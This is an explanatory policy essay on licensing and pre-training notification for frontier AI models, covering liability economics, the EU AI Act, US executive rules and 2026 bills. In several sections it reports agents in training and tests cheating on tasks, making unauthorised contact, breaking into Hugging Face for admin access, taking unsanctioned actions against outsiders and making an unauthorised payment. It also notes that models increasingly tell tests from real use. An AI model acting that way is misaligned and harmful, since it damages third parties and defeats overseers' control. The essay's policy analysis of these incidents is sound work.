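# Licensing the development and deployment of dual-use AI models

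## What it means to license an AI model

A licence is permission from a regulator to do something that would be illegal without it. Banks, drug makers, airlines and power station operators all need licences of some kind. Under a licensing regime for AI, a company would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing one of the most capable models. The regulator could attach conditions to the licence and revoke it later. Most proposals cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and leave smaller systems to ordinary law.

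### A dual-use model

These proposals stem from the worry that frontier models are dual-use, meaning their abilities serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Web browsers use such schemes to check that a website is authentic. A team that included researchers at two Dutch institutions had designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

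The model took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage. It worked as a group of software agents that read the literature, did the mathematics and ran computer experiments. The one researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, though their key strength is about half what their designers had assumed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was in danger.

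Here the attack helped the defenders. The US standards body publishes candidate schemes so that outsiders will find the flaws early, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before it told the public. But the same 60 hours of work on a scheme already in use could equip a thief or a hostile government. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a policy paper from researchers at universities, AI companies and non-profits, says that whether a model's action does harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see while the model is in development. It adds that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. A regulator of dual-use models therefore can't order the dangerous ability removed without giving up the defensive use as well.

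### The stages of a model's life

A regulator could step in at several points, and it matters a good deal which one the law picks.

During planning, the developer decides how large a model to train and secures the chips. The usual measure of size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, which is why many laws and bills use it to decide which developers they cover. California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training.

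During **training**, computers adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. In *AI Regulation*, a flowchart for overseeing civilian models, the AI governance researcher Shahar Avin proposes that developers start with a small version, have outsiders evaluate it, and then scale up in steps, with a new evaluation at each. If unexpected dangerous behaviour appeared, they would stop and report it to the regulator. From this stage on, the weights exist as files, and anyone who steals a copy has the model, even if the developer never planned to release it.

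**Internal deployment** is the use of a model by the company's own staff. The HAWK attack is an example. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, pointed out the day after Anthropic announced the result that Mythos was "(still) unreleased". A law that applied only to public release would not have covered that use. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023, noting that developers often try a model internally and on a small scale before they release it, and that some may never release it, preferring to sell what the model produces.

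In a public release, customers use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. The model's abilities can still grow after release, because users discover better ways to instruct it and connect it to new tools. For example, users found early on that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems. A safety assessment made at release can therefore become outdated even if no one retrains the model.

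Releasing a model's weights means letting anyone download its trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can undo this step. Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted copies on several websites within a week.

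### From a promise to a ban

Licensing is one of several measures a government can use, and public debate often confuses them. They differ in what a developer must do before it acts and in what the regulator can do if it objects to what it sees.

| Measure | What the developer must do before acting | What a dissatisfied regulator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing that the law requires; it keeps its own promise or breaks it | Criticise the company, or seek a binding law |
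| Disclosure | Publish certain facts about the model and its risks | Penalise a missing or false statement |
| Registration | Enter the company or the model in an official record | Penalise a failure to register, normally without judging safety |
| Notification | Tell the regulator what it is doing or plans to do | Ask questions and prepare; it needs some other legal power to stop the activity |
| Certification | Show an assessor that the model or company meets a standard | Have the certificate withheld or withdrawn, which closes the market only if the law makes the certificate compulsory |
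| Licence | Apply, and wait for permission | Refuse, impose conditions, suspend or withdraw |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity altogether | Prosecute anyone who goes ahead |

If the regulator never answers, a developer that needs a licence must wait, whereas one that only has to notify the regulator can go ahead. This difference is a better guide to whether a measure is a licence than its name in the statute, since lawmakers use the names loosely. A compulsory certificate works as a licence even if a private assessor issues it. A notification with a waiting period falls somewhere between the two, because the regulator can object during that period and stop the activity, but its silence counts as consent.

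A regulator can also have the power to remove a company from the market without licensing it. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar a person from serving as a director of a listed company, although nobody needs its permission to become one. They class such powers as enforcement by a supervisory authority, which penalises a breach after the fact, and describe licensing as the more preventive approach.

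One regime can combine several of these measures. In Avin's blueprint, which measures apply depends on the expected level of risk. A developer of a low-risk model faces only existing domestic and sector rules. A developer of a high-risk model needs permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process to train it. Training a very-high-risk model is a serious crime.

### What the licence covers

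"License AI" also doesn't specify what the regulator is approving. Anderljung and colleagues briefly note that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. In practice, there are at least four things it could license.

A licence for a **training run** comes earliest. The regulator approves a plan to train a particular model, and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before the run starts. Experimental aircraft are a rough precedent, since in the United States they need a special certificate and fly under special restrictions even though the flights are only research. A licence for a **model** comes later, once the model can be tested, and resembles drug approval. It normally governs release, though a legislature could extend it to internal deployment.

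A licence for a **company** depends on the quality of its security, staff and procedures. Banks in the European Union hold licences of this type, and supervisors can revoke them under certain conditions. Company licences suit a fast-moving industry because the company doesn't need to apply again for every new model, but the regulator may never rule on any one model unless the licence conditions require it. A licence for a **data centre** would apply to whoever operates the computers. The operator might need permission to run a facility above a certain size, and one of the conditions could be a duty to check its customers. Avin proposes the customer check without the facility licence. Firms that rent out computing power would have to identify developers and block any on a sanctions list.

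A small project from March 2023 shows how the choice changes who would need a license. Researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning (further training) Meta's LLaMA on sample answers from a model made by OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. They spent less than $600. Their model, Alpaca, was less capable than OpenAI's larger model, and they took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions stayed public.

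Alpaca was not dangerous. Suppose, though, that all three models had been powerful enough to worry a regulator:

- A licence for large training runs would have caught Meta and OpenAI. It would have missed Stanford, whose own run was tiny.
- A data-centre licence would have missed Stanford too, because a customer check designed for large training runs would hardly notice $600 worth of computing.
- A company licence would have caught the two firms, and Stanford only if the law also demanded a licence from anyone who modifies such a model.
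- A licence for the model would have obliged Stanford to apply before it put Alpaca online.

So only the model licence reliably covers the cheap copy. But if that licence were limited to public release, it would not have covered Mythos's work on HAWK. A regime meant to cover both cases would have to license more than one thing.

### Two laws that are not licences

SB 53 is the best-known American law on frontier models, and it mostly requires disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model "before, or concurrently with" its release, but doesn't need any official's approval. The law goes beyond disclosure in some respects, chiefly by making large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for and manage catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law. BillTrack50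 (2025), a legislation tracker, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million.

A developer that honestly reports a grave danger and releases the model anyway, in a way its own framework allows, has complied on the face of these provisions. Under a licence, the regulator could have refused to allow the release. In its findings, the California Legislature stated its intent "to create more transparency" and complained that developers' voluntary reporting had been uneven.

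The European Union's AI Act is a harder case, because its regulator can act against the model itself. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls the Act essentially product safety legislation, and its rules for general-purpose models fit that description. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It may also request measures to reduce risk where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission makes a request, the EU's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers there.

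That is a much stronger power than a Californian fine. It still isn't a licence, because the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release and the Commission has to initiate any action. For a model on the company's own servers, the difference may be weeks or months of exposure. For an open-weight model it is larger, because a recall can't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

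### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could withdraw the licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment. He told another senator that the scheme was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time.

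Others in the room were also open to licensing but had different ideas of what it would cover. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where a commission licenses the building of a plant. Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, preferred an approach like the US drug regulator's, in which a developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, before wide deployment. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted the need for a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

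In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework for AI legislation. The framework, archived in AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to "register" with an independent oversight body. Registering meant getting a licence, which would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, but the framework set no test for refusing a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

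Anderljung and colleagues, writing in July 2023, were more cautious than the senators. They considered licensing alongside self-regulation, certification and enforcement after the fact, and thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of the day could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. Altman later became less enthusiastic about licensing. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

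As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act makes the release of a frontier model depend on a licence.

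## The argument for requiring permission in advance

Companies can start most risky projects without asking anyone. If a project hurts people, they sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to be careful. Anyone who wants to license frontier models has to explain why that arrangement isn't good enough for them. The argument has five premises:

1. Some models can contribute to severe harm.
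2. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce.
3. The harm can come before release, or be irreversible.
4. Liability after the event deters too little.
5. A regulator can separate dangerous models from safe ones well enough to be worth the delay.

The first four are reasons to act before the models cause harm. Without the fifth, they justify concern about the models but give no reason to think that requiring an official's permission would help.

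### Severe harm

The evidence is stronger for hacking than for weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That is weaker evidence than tests showing that the models would help. A would-be attacker with good instructions also still needs materials, and the report says it remains difficult to judge how much of an obstacle that is.

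The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured hacking ability directly. It tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which was behind the HAWK attack. AISI found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, calls the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks a "step-change". It gives this skill as one of the main reasons Anthropic offered the model through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally.

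Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks that restricting powerful models makes society less safe. He argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would probably fail and would concentrate power. He wanted governments to support open development, so that everyone could use the best models and work out how to counter the harms. In the abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2023), he wrote that the balance between "defending society and empowering society to defend itself" is delicate, and warned that licensing could roll back gains of the Enlightenment.

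An incident in July 2026 gave him some support. OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

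A licence could, however, give defenders access first, as a restricted programme can. They would then have a head start, which they don't get if attackers can download the same model on the same day. Howard's objection is therefore strongest against a regime that can only allow or forbid a model outright. But somebody has to choose the defenders, and that person would have had to think of including Hugging Face before July.

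### Unpredictable abilities

A model gains its abilities through training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. The training target, such as predicting the next word, captures only part of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues conclude that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers often can't trace how a given input led to a given output.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the same problem with behaviour. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began communicating with one another during training in May and June, although the company had not enabled communication in many of the training environments. Unauthorised contact and elaborate attempts to cheat on tasks both became more common during a training run that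 contributed to the model. OpenAI believes the communication spread from other training, in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The company worked out much of this only after the breach.

If the developer can't foresee what a training run will produce, an official reading the application can't either. That is a serious problem for any licence that depends on judging a model before it exists. It matters less if the licence governs how the company conducts the run, as special restrictions do for experimental flights. Avin's stepwise scaling follows the same logic.

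A second difficulty is that training is no longer a single event. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, and from extra computing power while the model is in use. A permit for the initial run might have little to do with the system the company has a year later.

### Harm before release

In 2023 this premise rested mostly on reasoning about what might happen. Evidence for it emerged in 2026, when two companies and one government body found that agents in their own tests had acted against outsiders who had not consented. The companies' accounts are OpenAI's and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). AISI described its own incident, and the software developer Simon Willison quoted its technical report in Willison (2026), the source for the outcome.

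| Who ran the agents | When | What happened to outsiders | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and limited private data | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff made the connection the next day |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Models entered real systems of three organisations, in the worst case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure; the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |
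| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations; the attempts failed, with no known harm | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and had discovered or disclosed most of them months after they happened. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. By then OpenAI had sent warnings to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Anthropic's wider review found a fourth incident, according to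 SecurityWeek. The independent evaluator METR keeps a database of such events, and says in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or kept to themselves.

Sceptics can fairly point out that the damage was modest. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. On that view, companies need to run their tests better, and requiring a permit is irrelevant to the problem.

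But the damage probably stayed modest because of the agents' goals. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. In the process, they gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a person with the same access and worse intentions could have done far more damage.

Many of these incidents happened during safety tests, which complicates the case for licensing. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and licensing would require more of these tests. AISI's experience shows that a government can also lose control of a test, so containment rules would have to cover the regulator's own testers.

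Irreversibility is a separate matter, and it mainly concerns weights that a company has published or a thief has copied.

### Why liability may not be enough

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. But the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, so its expected payment is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion.

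Suppose that a safeguard costing $1 billion would remove the risk entirely. Society would gain $4 billion if the company bought it, but the company would be spending $1 billion to save half a billion, so owners who cared only about money would refuse. In general, the company's expected payment is *p* × min(*H*, *W*), where *p* is the chance of disaster, *H* the harm and *W* what the company is worth. This is less than the expected harm unless *W* is at least as large as *H*. Liability therefore works worst on poorer developers, which is a reason not to exempt companies from licensing just because they are small.

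This calculation assumes that the victims win in court. If they could prove their case only half the time, the expected payment would fall to $0.25 billion. Bengio and colleagues write that proof may be hard because several parties share responsibility for an AI system and it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Victims may not even know that anything happened, as with the organisations that Anthropic had to tell. After those incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that the necessary records may belong to the party that caused the harm, which may never look at them without an outside prompt.

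The obvious fix is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Victims no longer have to prove negligence, so they win more often, and in the example the expected payment rises back towards $0.5 billion. It can't exceed that amount, because the company still has only $50 billion.

Compulsory insurance deals with that limit. If the law required cover for the full $500 billion, an insurer would have to bear the $450 billion that the developer couldn't pay, and a fair premium would be $4.5 billion. Adding the developer's own expected liability of $0.5 billion gives $5 billion, which equals the expected harm. If the insurer waived the premium for a developer that bought the $1 billion safeguard, buying it would make financial sense.

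Requiring insurance would solve the problem without a regulator having to judge any model, but only if the insurer had $450 billion available and knew that the chance of a catastrophe was 1%. If the chance were really 0.1%, the fair premium would be $0.45 billion, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is right. A legislature could require less cover, but then part of the gap would return. If insurance raised the total payout to $100 billion, the expected payment at a 1% chance would be $1 billion, only just equal to the price of the safeguard.

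Compulsory insurance also resembles licensing, because a developer that can't find an insurer can't legally proceed. The insurer in effect decides whether it can go ahead. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it may be more careful than an official, or unwilling to cover anyone.

Developers have reasons other than lawsuits to be careful. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it added safeguards, and quotes Altman as saying "I think it is a good time to slow down". No law required this restraint, but it came after the breach, and OpenAI chose how long it would last. Bengio and colleagues warn that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

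### Whether a regulator can do better

A review can be worth doing even if the regulator sometimes makes mistakes. In the example above, a review that halved the danger would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile if the delay, paperwork and mistaken refusals cost less than that. For a model with an expected harm of $50 million, the same review would prevent only $25 million, and delaying a popular product for a few months could easily cost more. The economic argument therefore supports requiring licenses for very few models.

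It is uncertain how much danger a real review would remove. AISI's work on Mythos Preview suggests that a government body can recognise a jump in ability. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. And there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

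Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the drug approval process would suit frontier AI and found several places where it fits badly. For example, the regulated product is hard to define. Drug regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm to look for, whereas the harms from AI are deeply uncertain. Their objection to a simplistic copy of drug regulation leaves room for a version designed for AI.

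Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues (2024) assessed the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in the United States, and advised against rushing into heavy regulation. They argue that proposals often suffer from "regulatory mismatch", and that lawyers may call for things that are technically impossible while computer scientists call for things that are illegal. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, points out that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a test involves value judgements and may not always be technically possible. A new AI super-regulator could also clash with agencies that already have authority over uses of AI.

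The brief favours adverse-event reporting and third-party audits with government oversight, which would let officials learn about the risks and verify companies' claims without drastically expanding the government's own capacity. In 2026, a duty to report early signs of trouble might have alerted a regulator in May, well before the Hugging Face breach. But a company can report only what it understands. One OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp its significance. According to Engadget, OpenAI later said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

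Although reports don't replace the power to refuse permission, Guha and colleagues' preference for them is still a sensible place to start, because a regulator without them would have little basis for refusing anyone.

This argument assumes that developers apply for a licence. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that malicious developers wouldn't, because they could ignore the law. Governments would therefore have to monitor data centres for large training runs, and as training became cheaper, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller facilities. The two noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If frontier models followed the same path, a $100 million run would cost about $2.3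 million seven years later. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a licence limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but would gain "a few years" at most.

They also feared that licensing would leave the best models in the hands of a few companies, so that a flaw in one would affect thousands of products. A licensing rule could be both unenforceable and stifling if honest companies obeyed it and criminals didn't.

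Their cost argument is hard to dispute as a long-term forecast. OpenAI itself expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities behind the Hugging Face breach. The disagreement is over how much a few years' delay is worth. Defenders could use the licensed models during that time to find and repair flaws before everyone had equivalent models. That seems a considerable benefit in a field where models went from beginner exercises to multi-stage attacks in two years, but only if the defenders do the repairs.

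### Training or release

Most of the argument supports requiring a licence to release a model. By then the model is finished, so the regulator can test it for abilities that nobody predicted. Publishing weights is irreversible, which is another reason to check the model before release. The scale of the possible harm and the weakness of liability are reasons for some kind of control, but they do not determine when it should begin.

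Only the danger of harm before release requires the regulator to act earlier. OpenAI's research model would never have needed a release licence. Agents first reached the internet without permission during training, so a licence for internal deployment of the finished model would have come too late to prevent that. Anthropic's and AISI's incidents happened in tests, which a permit for the training run alone might not cover.

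It is less clear what a training licence would have changed. If OpenAI had needed to apply for one in April 2026, a regulator would probably have approved it, because the planned model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that preceded OpenAI's current flagship, and nobody yet knew how it would behave. The regulator could have insisted on properly isolated computers and close monitoring, which OpenAI strengthened after the breach, and on a duty to stop at the first sign of unauthorised access. It could then have suspended the licence in late May if OpenAI had told it what the team had seen.

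The case for licensing training thus mainly supports setting conditions and giving the regulator power to stop a run. A legislature could put the same conditions into an ordinary statute and punish breaches afterwards. Requiring permission adds only that the developer must show its containment works before the run begins. That might have helped in Anthropic's case, where neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the models could reach the internet, although an inspector could have missed it too. Under either approach, the regulator first has to know that a company is planning a run.

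## Telling the regulator before training begins

A regulator can most easily learn about a large training run if the law requires the company to report it. Such laws come in three designs, which differ in what happens between the report and the start of the run.

Under a notify-only rule, the developer reports its plan and can start training the same day. The regulator learns who is responsible for the training run and roughly how big it will be. It can ask questions, assign staff to test the finished model and warn other agencies. It can't change the run unless the developer agrees or another law gives it that power.

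Under a notify-and-wait rule, the developer reports its plan and then waits a fixed number of days before training. The regulator may learn no more than it would from a notice alone, but it gets the information while the developer can still tighten security or add a test. The regulator can object before the period ends. If it does nothing, training goes ahead.

Under a permission rule, which amounts to a licence for the training run, the company can't start until the regulator approves. Officials can keep asking questions until they are satisfied, and can change the plan by attaching conditions.

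### Borrowing from merger law

The best-known American example of notify-and-wait is merger control. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the two federal antitrust agencies and then, in most cases, wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, they can close the deal. An agency with concerns can issue a "second request" for far more documents. Supplying them often takes months, and the companies can't close until 30 days after they have done so. To block the deal, the agency generally has to persuade a court. A small percentage of deals get a second request.

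Congress created the waiting period because the agencies had often sued after a merger closed, when separating the two companies was slow and sometimes impossible. Intervening after training could also be too late, because thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist. A waiting period for AI training might give the regulator 30 days to read a notice, the power to demand the full security and test plans, and the right to ask a court to stop the run.

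The analogy is weaker in other ways. Antitrust agencies judge a merger by whether it may substantially lessen competition. Without an equivalent legal test for AI, the regulator would have 30 days to review a training run but no standard for deciding whether it should proceed. Officials can also study merging companies' sales and prices, but they can't study a model that doesn't exist yet. A workable test would therefore have to concern how the company will conduct the run, for example whether it can contain the model and stop training quickly.

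A fixed deadline also favours the developer if the regulator is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar feature in a proposal for pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A second request partly solves this by extending the deadline, but the regulator still has to read the first notice in time.

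### What a developer can know in advance

A notice could cover planned compute, the data centre, security, expected abilities and the test plan. Before training, developers know much more about some of these than about others.

Compute is the easiest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating it:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

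Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the most operations a chip can do per second, and *U* the share of that maximum the company expects to achieve. Suppose a company plans to use 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each can do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the company expects to achieve 40% of that. The run would take about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be from about 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^26.

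The company also knows where it will train, because it has to arrange the chips and electricity well in advance. An inspector can visit the site before the run and check whether security is in place.

Before training a model, developers mostly have to guess what it will be able to do. They can extrapolate from smaller models to forecast its scores on standard tests, and the Commission asks for such forecasts from companies that dispute how it classifies their model. But no one could have predicted from a forecast of average performance that a model would find an attack on HAWK, or that OpenAI's agents would start contacting one another.

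A test plan doesn't depend on forecasting. The company can decide in advance which tests it will run, when it will run them, who will see the results and what result would make it stop. The test plan may be the most useful part of a notice, because the regulator can later compare what the company did with what it promised.

### The American attempt

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report if they were developing or planning to develop a potential "dual-use foundation model". The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in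 which testers look for flaws by acting as attackers. On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified.

Commerce proposed quarterly reports in a draft rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report on the 15th of January, April, July and October on any run above 10^26 operations under way or planned for the next six months. The first notice could be short, but Commerce would then send questions on the topics in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

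The burden would have been small. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that drafted the rule, said the information was vital for making the technology safe and reliable. But the legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. Much of the draft therefore concerns the military's need for good models, and Commerce wanted to know both whether the models were dangerous and whether it should stimulate their development. The draft required only notification and did not let officials delay or forbid a training run.

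AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce finalised the rule, so there is no evidence on whether quarterly notices would have helped.

### The European rule

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which is in force, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The usual trigger is training compute above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

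Developers commit computing power before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, the first long stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the company must keep tracking its computing use and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold or looks likely to. These guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It said it would enforce the duties with fines from August 2026.

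In the notice, the company gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated that figure. It needn't describe the data centre, the security or the test plan. It may add arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, but its other duties continue while the Commission considers those arguments.

The duty also applies to models that a company means to sell or otherwise supply in the EU. The European Commission refers to training "with a view to placing the model on the market". OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so it might not have had to notify anyone in Europe.

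### A run that starts on 1 March

Suppose the company with 100,000 chips wants to start its 90-day run on 1 March and finish on 29 May. What a regulator would know, and when, depends heavily on when the company settled its plan. The table gives the latest date the company could first report without breaking the law. The last row shows a hypothetical 30-day waiting period modelled on merger law.

| Rule | Company settles its plan on 10 January | Company settles its plan on 20 February |
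| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Whenever Commerce next asks | Whenever Commerce next asks |
| Proposed Commerce rule | 15 January; if Commerce sends questions that day, answers by 14 February | 15 April, halfway through the run; answers by 15 May |
| EU AI Act | 24 January | 6 March, the sixth day of the run |
| 30-day waiting period | 29 January, for a start on 1 March | 20 February, for a start on 23 March |

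The proposed Commerce rule works well if the company plans early. By mid-February, officials would know how the company planned to protect the training run, although they could only ask it to improve that protection. The Commission would have the figure 3.1 × 10^26 and a paragraph on how the company calculated it. Under the waiting period, the regulator would have all of February to object.

If the company plans a run late, only the waiting period gives the regulator any time before training starts. The quarterly timetable works poorly here, because a company that makes a plan just after the January date doesn't have to report it until April. Commerce could have fixed this by also requiring notice a set number of days before each run.

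In the late case, the waiting period keeps the company from using 100,000 chips for the run for 22 days. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $106 million, less whatever the company earns by using them for something else. But companies probably don't finalize many runs of this size only ten days ahead, and a company that files its notice when it books the chips loses nothing. A permission rule would be harder to plan around, since the regulator might not decide until April or later.

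Reports on these dates would not have revealed what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. The agents' unauthorised contact began in May, between the April and July reports on the Commerce timetable, so a duty to give early notice needs to be paired with a duty to report problems during the run.

### The bills of 2026

As of December 2026, no leading bill in Congress appears to require notice before training. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and mentions no such duty. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to audit developers. The July version included registration, but a company can register without giving notice of its next training run.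 Under that version, a new under secretary of Commerce would receive registrations and incident reports (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the regulator notice before training. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal deployment, and would let CAISI set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". These evaluators would probably hear about a large training run before it started, and CAISI would struggle to enforce a limit on inputs such as compute without asking what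 the company planned to use. So the bill might produce such notice as a by-product, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

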